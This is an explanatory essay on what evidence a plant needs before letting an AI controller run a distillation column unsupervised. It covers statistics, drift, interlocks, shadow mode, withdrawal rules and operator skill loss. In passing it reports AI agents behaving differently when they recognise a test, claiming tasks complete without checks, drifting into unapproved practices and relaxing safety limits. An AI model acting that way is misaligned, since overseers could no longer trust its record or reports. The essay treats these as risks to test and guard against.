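*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. Conditions may drift into a range that the software handles badly and stay there for a while. A first failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions may keep getting harder, as when an aircraft flies into worsening weather.

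Their model needs two numbers. Let $x$ be the chance that any given hour contains a failure, and $q$ the chance of a failure in the hour after one. If $q = x$, the hours are independent, and if $q$ is larger, failures cluster. The chance of $n$ clean hours in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-q)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

Suppose a controller fails in one hour out of every 1,000. If the hours are independent, it has about a 1% chance of a clean six months. If each failing hour has a 90% chance of leading to another, failures last ten hours on average and the chance of a clean six months rises to 64%, even though the controller spends the same share of its time failing. If a failing hour always leads to another ($q = 1$), the chance of a clean run is $1-x$ however long the run lasts, so 4,380 hours provide no more evidence than one.

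As a result, a long clean run can even reduce confidence. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a controller averages one event a year. They see a 5% chance that it is much worse but the trial can't show it, perhaps because conditions are too easy or the laboratory test misses the fault. The run is certain to look clean if the problem is hidden, but a controller that averages one event a year becomes less likely to have a clean run as time passes. Six clean months therefore raise the chance of a hidden problem from 5% to 8%, and two clean years raise it to 28%.

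Salako and Zhao show how sensitive a strict reliability claim can be to doubts about whether tests are independent. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the chance of failure per test is 0.000047. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, or one failure in ten tests.

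The second bound is so high because conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst correlation that the evidence allows. Assuming independence does less harm if the correlation is mild or the software is so simple that it might have no faults. Few people would claim that a neural network is that simple. A few failures can also help, because they show that the trial can reveal them. Plant staff can check this without waiting for a real failure by sending the laboratory a sample they know to be bad.

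### Slow drift

A controller can get worse gradually, with no obvious moment for an operator to intervene. In *Switching off*, Boder describes this in conventional advanced controllers, which rely on a mathematical model of the process. The model may be right when engineers install it but wrong later, for example if the unit's feed rate changes. Boder's evidence is his 39 years of work on industrial digital systems rather than measured failure rates.

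A controller can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose deposits slowly build up in a heat exchanger, and the controller opens the steam valve further to keep the temperature constant. If the valve starts half open and opens by another five percentage points a month, it will be 80% open after six months. After ten months it will be fully open, and the controller will be unable to increase the heating. The log for the first six months would show no interventions, but a chart of the valve position would show the valve opening steadily.

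Drift also breaks the assumption of a constant failure rate. Suppose a controller starts with one event every two years on average, but the rate doubles every six months. It has a 70% chance of a clean first six months, but only about a 6% chance of a clean fourth six months.

Operators can contribute to drift too. Boder was once called to a refinery where the software that optimised a large unit had been off for some time. Over the years, operators had tightened most of the limits within which the controllers could move the process, until the software could adjust almost nothing. He says this is the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

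If a plant tightens the controller's limits over a six-month trial, the record could be clean because the controller hardly does anything. None of these changes looks like an override on its own. If the plant later widens the limits to get the promised savings, the controller will start making moves that its record doesn't cover. The plant should log every change to the limits during the trial.

A software agent can drift even when its model version stays the same. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) defines behavioural drift as an agent's gradual departure from its instructions, under sustained pressure from its environment, without any change to the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues predict that agents with long-term memory will form working practices that nobody approved and that never raise an alarm. For example, a maintenance agent might remember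 that supervisors often agreed to postpone lubrication when production was behind. It could start postponing lubrication routinely, and the bearings might not fail until the following year.

### Failures that units share

Clean runs on individual units give little evidence of what happens if they all fail together. Suppose six columns each pass a six-month trial, each with its own operator, and the plant then keeps one operator on call for all six. That operator can deal with one column in trouble, but if the network connecting the six controllers goes down, they have to recover all six columns at once, which none of the trials tested.

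Some shared failures have a fixed date. If engineers install security certificates that expire after a year, all the controllers can run cleanly for six months and later lose their connections on the same day. Running more columns for the same six months wouldn't reveal this fault, but someone could find it in minutes by checking the certificates.

A failure can also spread from one system to another. Sharma and Pursiainen point to electricity and communications as hubs through which a small fault can affect many other services. They don't estimate how often this happens, and a trial on one column couldn't provide that estimate either.

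Units may also interfere with each other once they are all autonomous. Suppose several columns draw on the same supply of waste heat, and the plant tests one AI controller at a time while operators run the others. The operators may leave enough heat for the controller on trial. When AI controllers run all the columns, each may respond to a shortage by taking more heat, which makes the shortage worse for the rest. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) names coordination failure and model drift as the primary ways that agent-controlled systems fail.

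### Severe events

An intervention count gives a spoiled batch the same weight as a fire. Suppose one controller has ten minor events a year that cost \$1,000 each, or \$10,000 a year. Another has no minor events but causes a \$1 million accident once in 20 years, which averages \$50,000 a year. The second controller costs five times as much on average, yet it has a 97.5% chance of a clean six months, compared with less than 1% for the first.

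Counting minor events separately doesn't solve the problem, because a plant can have many of them before it has a severe one. In the offshore records that Hilditch and McNay analysed, 5.8% of gas releases were major. If each release had that chance of being major, about half of platforms with 12 releases would have had no major ones. Their staff might conclude that their leaks are always small.

A plant can record how severe each event was and how close it came to being worse, but it still needs other evidence about severe events.

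### What changes when the supervisor leaves

The trial tests the AI system together with its supervisor, so a plant that then lets the AI run unsupervised is relying on an arrangement it hasn't tested.

The early stages in Yokkaichi show how much a supervisor can affect the record. Before the AI took direct control, operators spent six months entering its settings by hand, according to Control Global. This was the opposite of a zero-intervention run, because operators decided whether to use each setting, and the ones they rejected never reached the column. If the AI had made 100 bad recommendations and operators had caught 99, only one would have reached the column, and the column's record would have looked very good.

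Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier", even after it took control. Rule-based limits also restrict what it can do, so the four years of operation, like the first 35 days, are evidence for the AI and its safeguards together.

A supervisor also does many things that don't appear in an intervention log. When the supervisor leaves, the plant may lose:

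- **Adjustments elsewhere in the plant.** An operator may ask the upstream unit for a steadier feed, or keep a flow low because a certain pump trips at high flow. Boder notes that controllers can lack a limit that operators consider important.
- **Informal checks.** Field operators feel for vibration, smell for leaks and listen for trouble in pumps. An operator who looks in on one column may also notice a problem on the next.
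- **Simple physical actions.** Control Global's *Remote operations require a different design mindset* gives the example of an air compressor that needs someone to open a panel and press a reset button after an alarm.
- **Responses to alarms.** A safety study may count on an operator to act when an alarm sounds, even if no such alarm occurred during the trial.
- **Decisions about whether to continue.** Someone has to judge whether to keep running near a limit, reduce production or shut down.

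The alarm responses matter most for safety. Hazard studies and safety integrity level (SIL) assessments have traditionally assumed human intervention, Javeed Mohammed of the engineering company Fluor Canada said at a conference covered by Control Global. Suppose a study estimates one dangerous upset every ten years and assumes the operator will stop nine out of ten. The expected rate of uncontrolled upsets would be one per century with the operator and one per decade without. A six-month run would have at least a 95% chance of containing no uncontrolled upset in either case, so it could hardly reveal the difference. The plant needs to redo the safety study before it removes the operator.

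Some of the supervisor's work can be automated. David Strobhar, a specialist in how people operate process plants, argues in Chemical Processing's *Tasks to Activities* that sensors can replace any check that relies on an operator's senses. He thinks a person must still decide whether to continue, because past data can't settle what a plant ought to do. But the offshore figures give reason for caution even about the sensors, since fixed detectors missed 36% of the major gas releases. Those releases were recorded only because someone or something else noticed them. A plant that replaces an operator's sense of smell with a gas detector therefore needs evidence about the detector as well as the AI.

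Removing people can also prevent some failures. Yokogawa says ending manual valve adjustments in Yokkaichi helped prevent human error, although it gives no error counts. But a person who stays on call may lose the skill to take over, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent's own performance figures would not show this loss.

A language-model agent may also behave differently once supervision ends. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reported that some models were less likely to take covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested. A supervised record may therefore overstate how well such an agent will behave alone.

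## What should an autonomy test require besides a clean run?

A clean run covers only the conditions that occurred while somebody was watching. Other tests of the AI system can cover some of the remaining conditions. No set of tests will find every problem, so the plant also needs protection that is separate from the AI system, a narrow permission to operate autonomously, and a rule for withdrawing that permission.

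### Shadow mode

A bad decision does no harm in shadow mode, because nobody carries it out. Shadow mode can also fill gaps that cautious operators leave in the record. If an operator switches the column to manual before a storm, the controller can keep calculating the valve positions it would have set, for engineers to study afterwards. A plant can also run a retrained controller in shadow mode while the old version still controls the process.

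Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese bank for money-laundering risks. In shadow mode it processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The bank would have been legally liable for such misses. A simulation test then traced them to a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Even without the misses, the 27 correct cases would have been weak evidence, since at 95% confidence they are consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%.

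Shadow mode is better at exposing a bad controller than at showing that one is good, especially if the controller acts continuously, because its decisions are not carried out. Suppose the controller calls for opening the steam valve by two percentage points and the operator leaves the valve alone. A minute later the column is still too cold, so the controller calls for two more. The test can't show whether the first move would have been enough, or whether the controller would have overshot and then oscillated. The operators in Yokkaichi partly avoided this problem by entering the AI's settings by hand, since the settings they accepted did reach the column.

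### Simulation and deliberate faults

A condition that arises once every two years will probably not occur in a six-month run, but a simulator can produce it in minutes. Engineers can also disturb the real column on purpose, for example by changing the feed rate, sending the controller a false sensor reading or cutting its network link. They should test dangerous disturbances, such as a loss of cooling water, only in the simulator.

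The formula for good batches in a row also works for disturbances. If engineers pick 59 at random from an agreed list and the controller handles them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5% of the disturbances on the list. That limit applies to the list as a whole. If the 59 include ten losses of cooling water, handling all ten is still consistent with failing up to 26% of the time when cooling is lost. If engineers are mainly worried about cooling water, they need to simulate its loss 59 times, with different starting conditions.

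The results also depend on how closely the simulator matches the plant. Suppose a controller handles 300 simulated losses of cooling water, which supports a failure rate below 1%. In the real plant, a valve sticks in one out of ten such losses, but the simulator leaves this out. If the controller always fails when the valve sticks, its true failure rate could be as high as 11%. Engineers can reduce this risk by replaying disturbances from the plant's history and checking that the simulated column behaves as the real one did, though this can't cover disturbances the plant has never had.

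Zhang and colleagues predict that an agent managing a power grid could choose a simulator too crude for the decision it has to make. The people who run the test should therefore decide in advance which simulator's results will count.

The list of disturbances will also have gaps. Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare from structured descriptions of each industry's rules. These scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, leaving about half untested. A common method that builds scenarios around invented users covered 33.1%. The advantage of Tuan and Sanyal's method over simply prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

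The list should also include combinations of disturbances, because a storm can chill the column, interrupt the electricity supply and keep the operator busy elsewhere all at once.

### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions and limits within which the AI system may act. Tuan and Sanyal define it by the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must always hold, the outside rules that apply, and how independently it may act. In their example, an agent may report a suspicious payment but may not approve a loan, and it must never tell customers it has reported them. A run complies only if every step does, so an agent that breaks a rule halfway through fails even if the final result looks right.

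For the column, the envelope would specify the valves and set limits on feed rate, air temperature and pressure. Reviewers would compare those limits with the operating record, which can cover the full range of each variable and still miss important combinations. For example, the trial might include feed rates from 70% to 100% of capacity and air temperatures from -5°C to 35°C, but high feed rates only in summer. It would then provide no evidence about high feed rates in winter, so the plant should either test them or exclude them from the envelope. Reviewers should also check for limits that operators tightened during the trial.

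A review covers only the variables that somebody thought to include. A faulty sensor can also make the column appear inside the envelope when it isn't.

### The safety case

A safety case connects all this evidence to the decision. Feng and colleagues describe its parts as objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For the column, the claim that it can run safely without somebody watching depends on several smaller claims:

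- The controller seldom needs help. The operating record supports this.
- It copes with uncommon disturbances. The injected disturbances support this.
- Its failures don't turn into accidents. Tests of the interlocks support this.
- Somebody finds out about a failure and can take over in time. Tests of the alarms and takeover drills support this.
- All of this stays true after a change. This depends on the rules for handling changes.

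Six clean months at a plant, on their own, support the first claim and perhaps part of the second. Setting out the argument this way makes it easy to see where evidence is missing.

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to succeed, and they can choose evidence that suits them. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body run its own private tests and then issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent or its environment changed, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

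### Independent protection

Interlocks can greatly reduce the reliability that the operating record has to demonstrate. Suppose a plant can tolerate one release of flammable vapour in 1,000 years. Without an interlock, the controller must meet that limit alone. With an interlock that fails on at most one demand in 100, the controller could create a dangerous condition once every ten years and the plant would still meet the limit.

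| Interlock | Fails on at most | Dangerous conditions the AI may create | Clean running needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 1 in 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 | 1 in 100 years | 300 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 demand in 100 | 1 in 10 years | 30 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 a year | 3 years |

Four similar columns could collect three years of exposure in nine months. Nobody could collect 3,000.

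This calculation assumes that the controller and the interlock fail independently. Suppose they share a temperature sensor, and 10% of dangerous conditions start with a fault in it. The SIL 2 interlock in the table would miss those conditions and fail on about 11 demands in 100 instead of one. The interlock therefore needs its own sensors. The figures also apply only if the interlock has to act no more than about once a year, because IEC 61508 treats more frequent demands differently. A controller that trips its interlocks every month is relying on them as part of normal control.

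The AI must also be unable to change the safety interlocks that limit it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists bypassed safety processes and models that drift over time among the risks of using AI in industrial control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued this guidance jointly with security agencies in six other countries. A plant can deny the AI access to the interlock settings and compare those settings before and after the trial.

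A software agent needs a similar check on how it defines a problem, because it might relax a safety limit to find a workable schedule. Zhang and colleagues propose a separate layer that can veto the agent's definition of the problem rather than its actions.

Interlocks can't fully replace a supervisor because they act only on hazards that engineers foresaw and usually don't prevent off-specification product. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the guidance closes by emphasising human involvement in decisions, as well as failsafes and anomaly detection. A plant that follows this guidance would keep a person responsible for the column even after nobody has to watch it.

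### Partial grants

A plant can let the AI act alone on one task, on one shift or within a small range of valve travel. ENEOS Materials let its AI in Yokkaichi control only two valves on one column. The company chose a process that still needed frequent operator action and left conventional controls in place where they worked well, Control Global reports. Frequent operator action also makes testing easier, because if operators adjust a valve many times a day, staff soon have hundreds of decisions to compare with the controller's. They would have almost none for a task that comes up once a year.

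*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives an invented example of separate permissions for different tasks. A software team lets an agent install routine updates on its own, but a human must approve its plan before it changes login code. Three months later, the updates have caused no incidents and two of the login changes have raised serious questions, so the team reconsiders each permission based on that task's record. The example doesn't include the number of updates, but even thirty without a problem would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

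In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose agents that handle narrowly defined standard cases alone and refer every deviation to a person. Their position paper is written for small and medium-sized companies and includes no field study. They advise these companies not to start with safety-critical production control. The weakness of such an agent is that it can only refer deviations it recognises, so it will process a non-standard invoice that looks standard.

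A limit on valve travel does not require such judgement from the AI. If the controller can move a valve only five percentage points from an operator-approved setting, the limit reduces the damage a bad decision can do. But a tight limit can also prevent a good response, such as when a sudden loss of feed requires a move of 20 points. A clean record within five points is poor evidence that the controller would perform well with a limit of ten, so the plant should treat a wider limit as a new grant of autonomy.

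Granting autonomy only on the day shift keeps help nearby, since more engineers are usually on site then. However, six months of 12-hour day shifts provide only three months of autonomous operation, none of it at night.

### Rules that withdraw autonomy

Several 2026 proposals would make autonomy easier to lose than to gain, as the Cloud Security Alliance does with its automatic demotion. All of them concern software agents, and none has results from an industrial site.

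Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, would promote an agent one skill at a time. For each promotion, people must be correcting the agent's work less often than they were three evaluation periods earlier, and less often than a fixed limit. An automatic quality score, if available, must also be high enough, and a person must approve the promotion. Taken literally, this rule would exclude an agent with a perfect record, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

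Demotion would need no approval. The agent would automatically lose the skill if corrections became too frequent or its inputs too unfamiliar. But once an agent works alone, fewer people check its output, so corrections may become rarer even if errors don't. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can mean reviewers are inattentive, and they recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They also rely on automatic quality scores after promotion. Their small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, tested these scores using a language model as the judge, but didn't test the promotion and demotion rules.

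Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels for coding agents, each with its own evidence requirements. An agent would drop a level when replayed tests or live results crossed a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. The agent's own report can't serve as the evidence. In the 45 real sessions they studied, no check ran between the edit and the completion claim in 57.8% of the cases where an agent edited code and then marked a task as complete. The sessions came from a single developer, and the prototype recorded whether a check ran but not whether the code passed it.

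*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence behind it stops applying, even if the agent hasn't changed. If engineers tested a trading agent in calm markets that later become turbulent, the agent might lose the right to trade alone until conditions return to normal. For the column, the equivalent would be a cold spell colder than any in the trial.

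Shajari also attaches to each order the version number of the permission under which the agent issued it, and the system rejects any order still on its way when that permission changes. A column's control system could similarly ignore valve movements that the AI requested before losing its permission. Shajari has tested the method only in simulated trading.

Withdrawing autonomy is harder when an AI runs a physical process than it is for most software agents. Invoices can wait if the agent handling them stops, but a column keeps running, and a sudden handover to an operator who is busy with another unit could cause the accident that withdrawal was meant to prevent. The plant therefore needs a safe state for the column, such as conventional control or a controlled shutdown. It should also distinguish reasons to remove the AI at once from reasons to bring an operator back at the start of the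 next shift.

### Operators who no longer practise

The safe state may depend on operators who can still run the column by hand. Zhang and colleagues warn that this skill fades. They give no data, but evidence from other fields supports part of their concern.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. A column operator might likewise remember how to move a valve but take longer to work out which one to move.

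Skill may also fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. But if the AI caused it, the doctors lost skill in less time than a six-month trial takes.

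Zhang and colleagues propose regular drills as a condition for keeping the highest levels of autonomy. The plant withdraws the agent and checks whether the staff on duty can take over within the time the process allows. It should hold some drills without warning and include every crew, because testing only the best day-shift operator would reveal little about the others. The plant can leave the agent running in shadow mode during the drill so engineers can compare its decisions with the operators'.

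Drills can reveal a large loss of skill but not a small one. Twelve successful drills in a year are consistent with crews failing to take over up to 22% of the time.

### A complete gate for one column

The following test is for a hypothetical AI controller that sets two valves on a distillation column. The plant can tolerate the controller needing human intervention fewer than six times a year. A severe event is one that releases flammable vapour or injures somebody, or would have done either without an interlock.

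| Part of the gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named software version may set the reflux and steam valves, each within ten percentage points of an approved setting. Normal running only, within the feed rates and air temperatures covered by the trial. |
| Permission | Nobody has to watch the column. An operator stays on site and can take over within 15 minutes. |
| Before the trial | Four weeks in shadow mode. The simulator reproduces ten past disturbances closely enough. |
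| Operating record | At most one needed intervention in 9.5 months of exposure, and no severe event. |
| Injected disturbances | 59, drawn at random from an agreed list. The controller handles all of them without help from an operator or an interlock. |
| Protection | The interlocks use their own sensors and pass a test before and after the trial. Their settings stay unchanged, and the AI can't alter them. |
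| Staff | Every crew takes over successfully in an unannounced drill before the grant, and again every three months. |
| Change rule | A retrained or replaced model starts the trial again. A replacement sensor pauses the permission until engineers have checked it. Any change to the interlocks suspends the permission until the plant has redone its safety study. |
| Withdrawal rule | A severe event removes the AI at once. Three or more events in any six months bring an operator back at the next shift. The controller then needs a new trial. |

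An engineer from outside the project decides which interventions were needed and counts doubtful ones as needed. Hours with an injected disturbance don't count towards the 9.5 months because they aren't normal running.

A controller that needs help once a year has an 81% chance of meeting the operating-record requirement. The disturbance test is harder for a good controller to pass. If the same controller fails 1% of disturbances, it has only a 55% chance of handling 59 in a row, so its chance of passing both parts is about 45%. If that is too low, the plant can inject 93 disturbances and allow one failure, which supports the same 5% claim and raises the chance of passing both parts to about 62%.

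The withdrawal rule works in a similar way. For a controller that has one event a year, the chance of three or more in a given six months is

$$1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2}\right) \approx 1.4\%$$

For a controller that has six events a year, the chance is 58%. But the plant will check the previous six months after every event, which makes it more likely that a controller will lose its permission through bad luck. The good controller has about a 5% chance of losing its permission in the first year, and roughly a one in four chance over five years. The bad one has an 88% chance of losing it within a year.

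One year is a long time to wait to remove a bad controller. A limit of two events in six months would be faster but would give the good controller a 9% chance of losing its permission in a given six months. The plant can accept the slower rule because these events mostly spoil product, and the interlocks and the severe-event rule deal with the dangerous events.

### How the plant finds events once nobody watches

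Once the AI is granted autonomy, nobody is there to intervene, so an empty intervention log is not evidence that the AI is working well. The plant has to count failures and near misses instead, and it needs instruments to detect them.

An analyser can measure the product's purity every few minutes, and a laboratory sample on each shift can check the analyser. The control system can record every interlock trip and raise an alarm when a valve stays at its limit for half an hour or the controller stops sending signals. Once a month, an engineer can review a sample of ordinary hours and any hours in which the column came close to its limits. Anything that would have needed an operator counts as an event, even if the column recovered by luck.

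Missed events weaken the withdrawal rule. If the instruments detect only half of all events, a controller with six events a year appears to have three, and its chance of triggering the rule in six months falls from 58% to 19%. The plant should therefore measure how reliably the instruments detect events before the operator leaves, by comparing what they detected during the trial with what the operator and the later audits found. If the instruments missed events that the operator caught, the plant isn't ready to remove the operator, even if the controller performed well.

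Engineers should keep testing detection after the trial. They can send the laboratory a sample they know to be bad, as they should have done during the trial, or simulate a stuck valve and time how long somebody takes to respond.

### Which parts are judgement

Only a few of the numbers in the gate are calculated. The 9.5 months follows from the limit of six events a year, the 95% confidence level and the decision to allow one event. The 59 follows from the 5% limit and the same confidence level. The 1.4% follows from the withdrawal rule and an assumed rate of one event a year. All three also depend on events or disturbances being independent, and the 9.5 months and the 1.4% depend on a constant event rate.

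People chose the other requirements. The limit of six a year comes from the earlier estimate of what a spell of bad product costs, and a plant with more valuable product would need a lower limit. The 15 minutes should come from a study of how quickly the column can get into trouble, plus a safety margin that somebody has to choose. Engineers decide what counts as a severe event, when the simulator is close enough to the plant, and how far the controller may move a valve. They also write the list of disturbances, which probably affects the value of the test more than the choice between 59 and 93.

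These choices can greatly change the result. A plant that could tolerate 12 events a year and accepted 90% confidence would need a trial of only 3.9 months, again with one event allowed. A plant should therefore write down the reason for each choice before the trial starts, while nobody knows which choices would let the controller pass.
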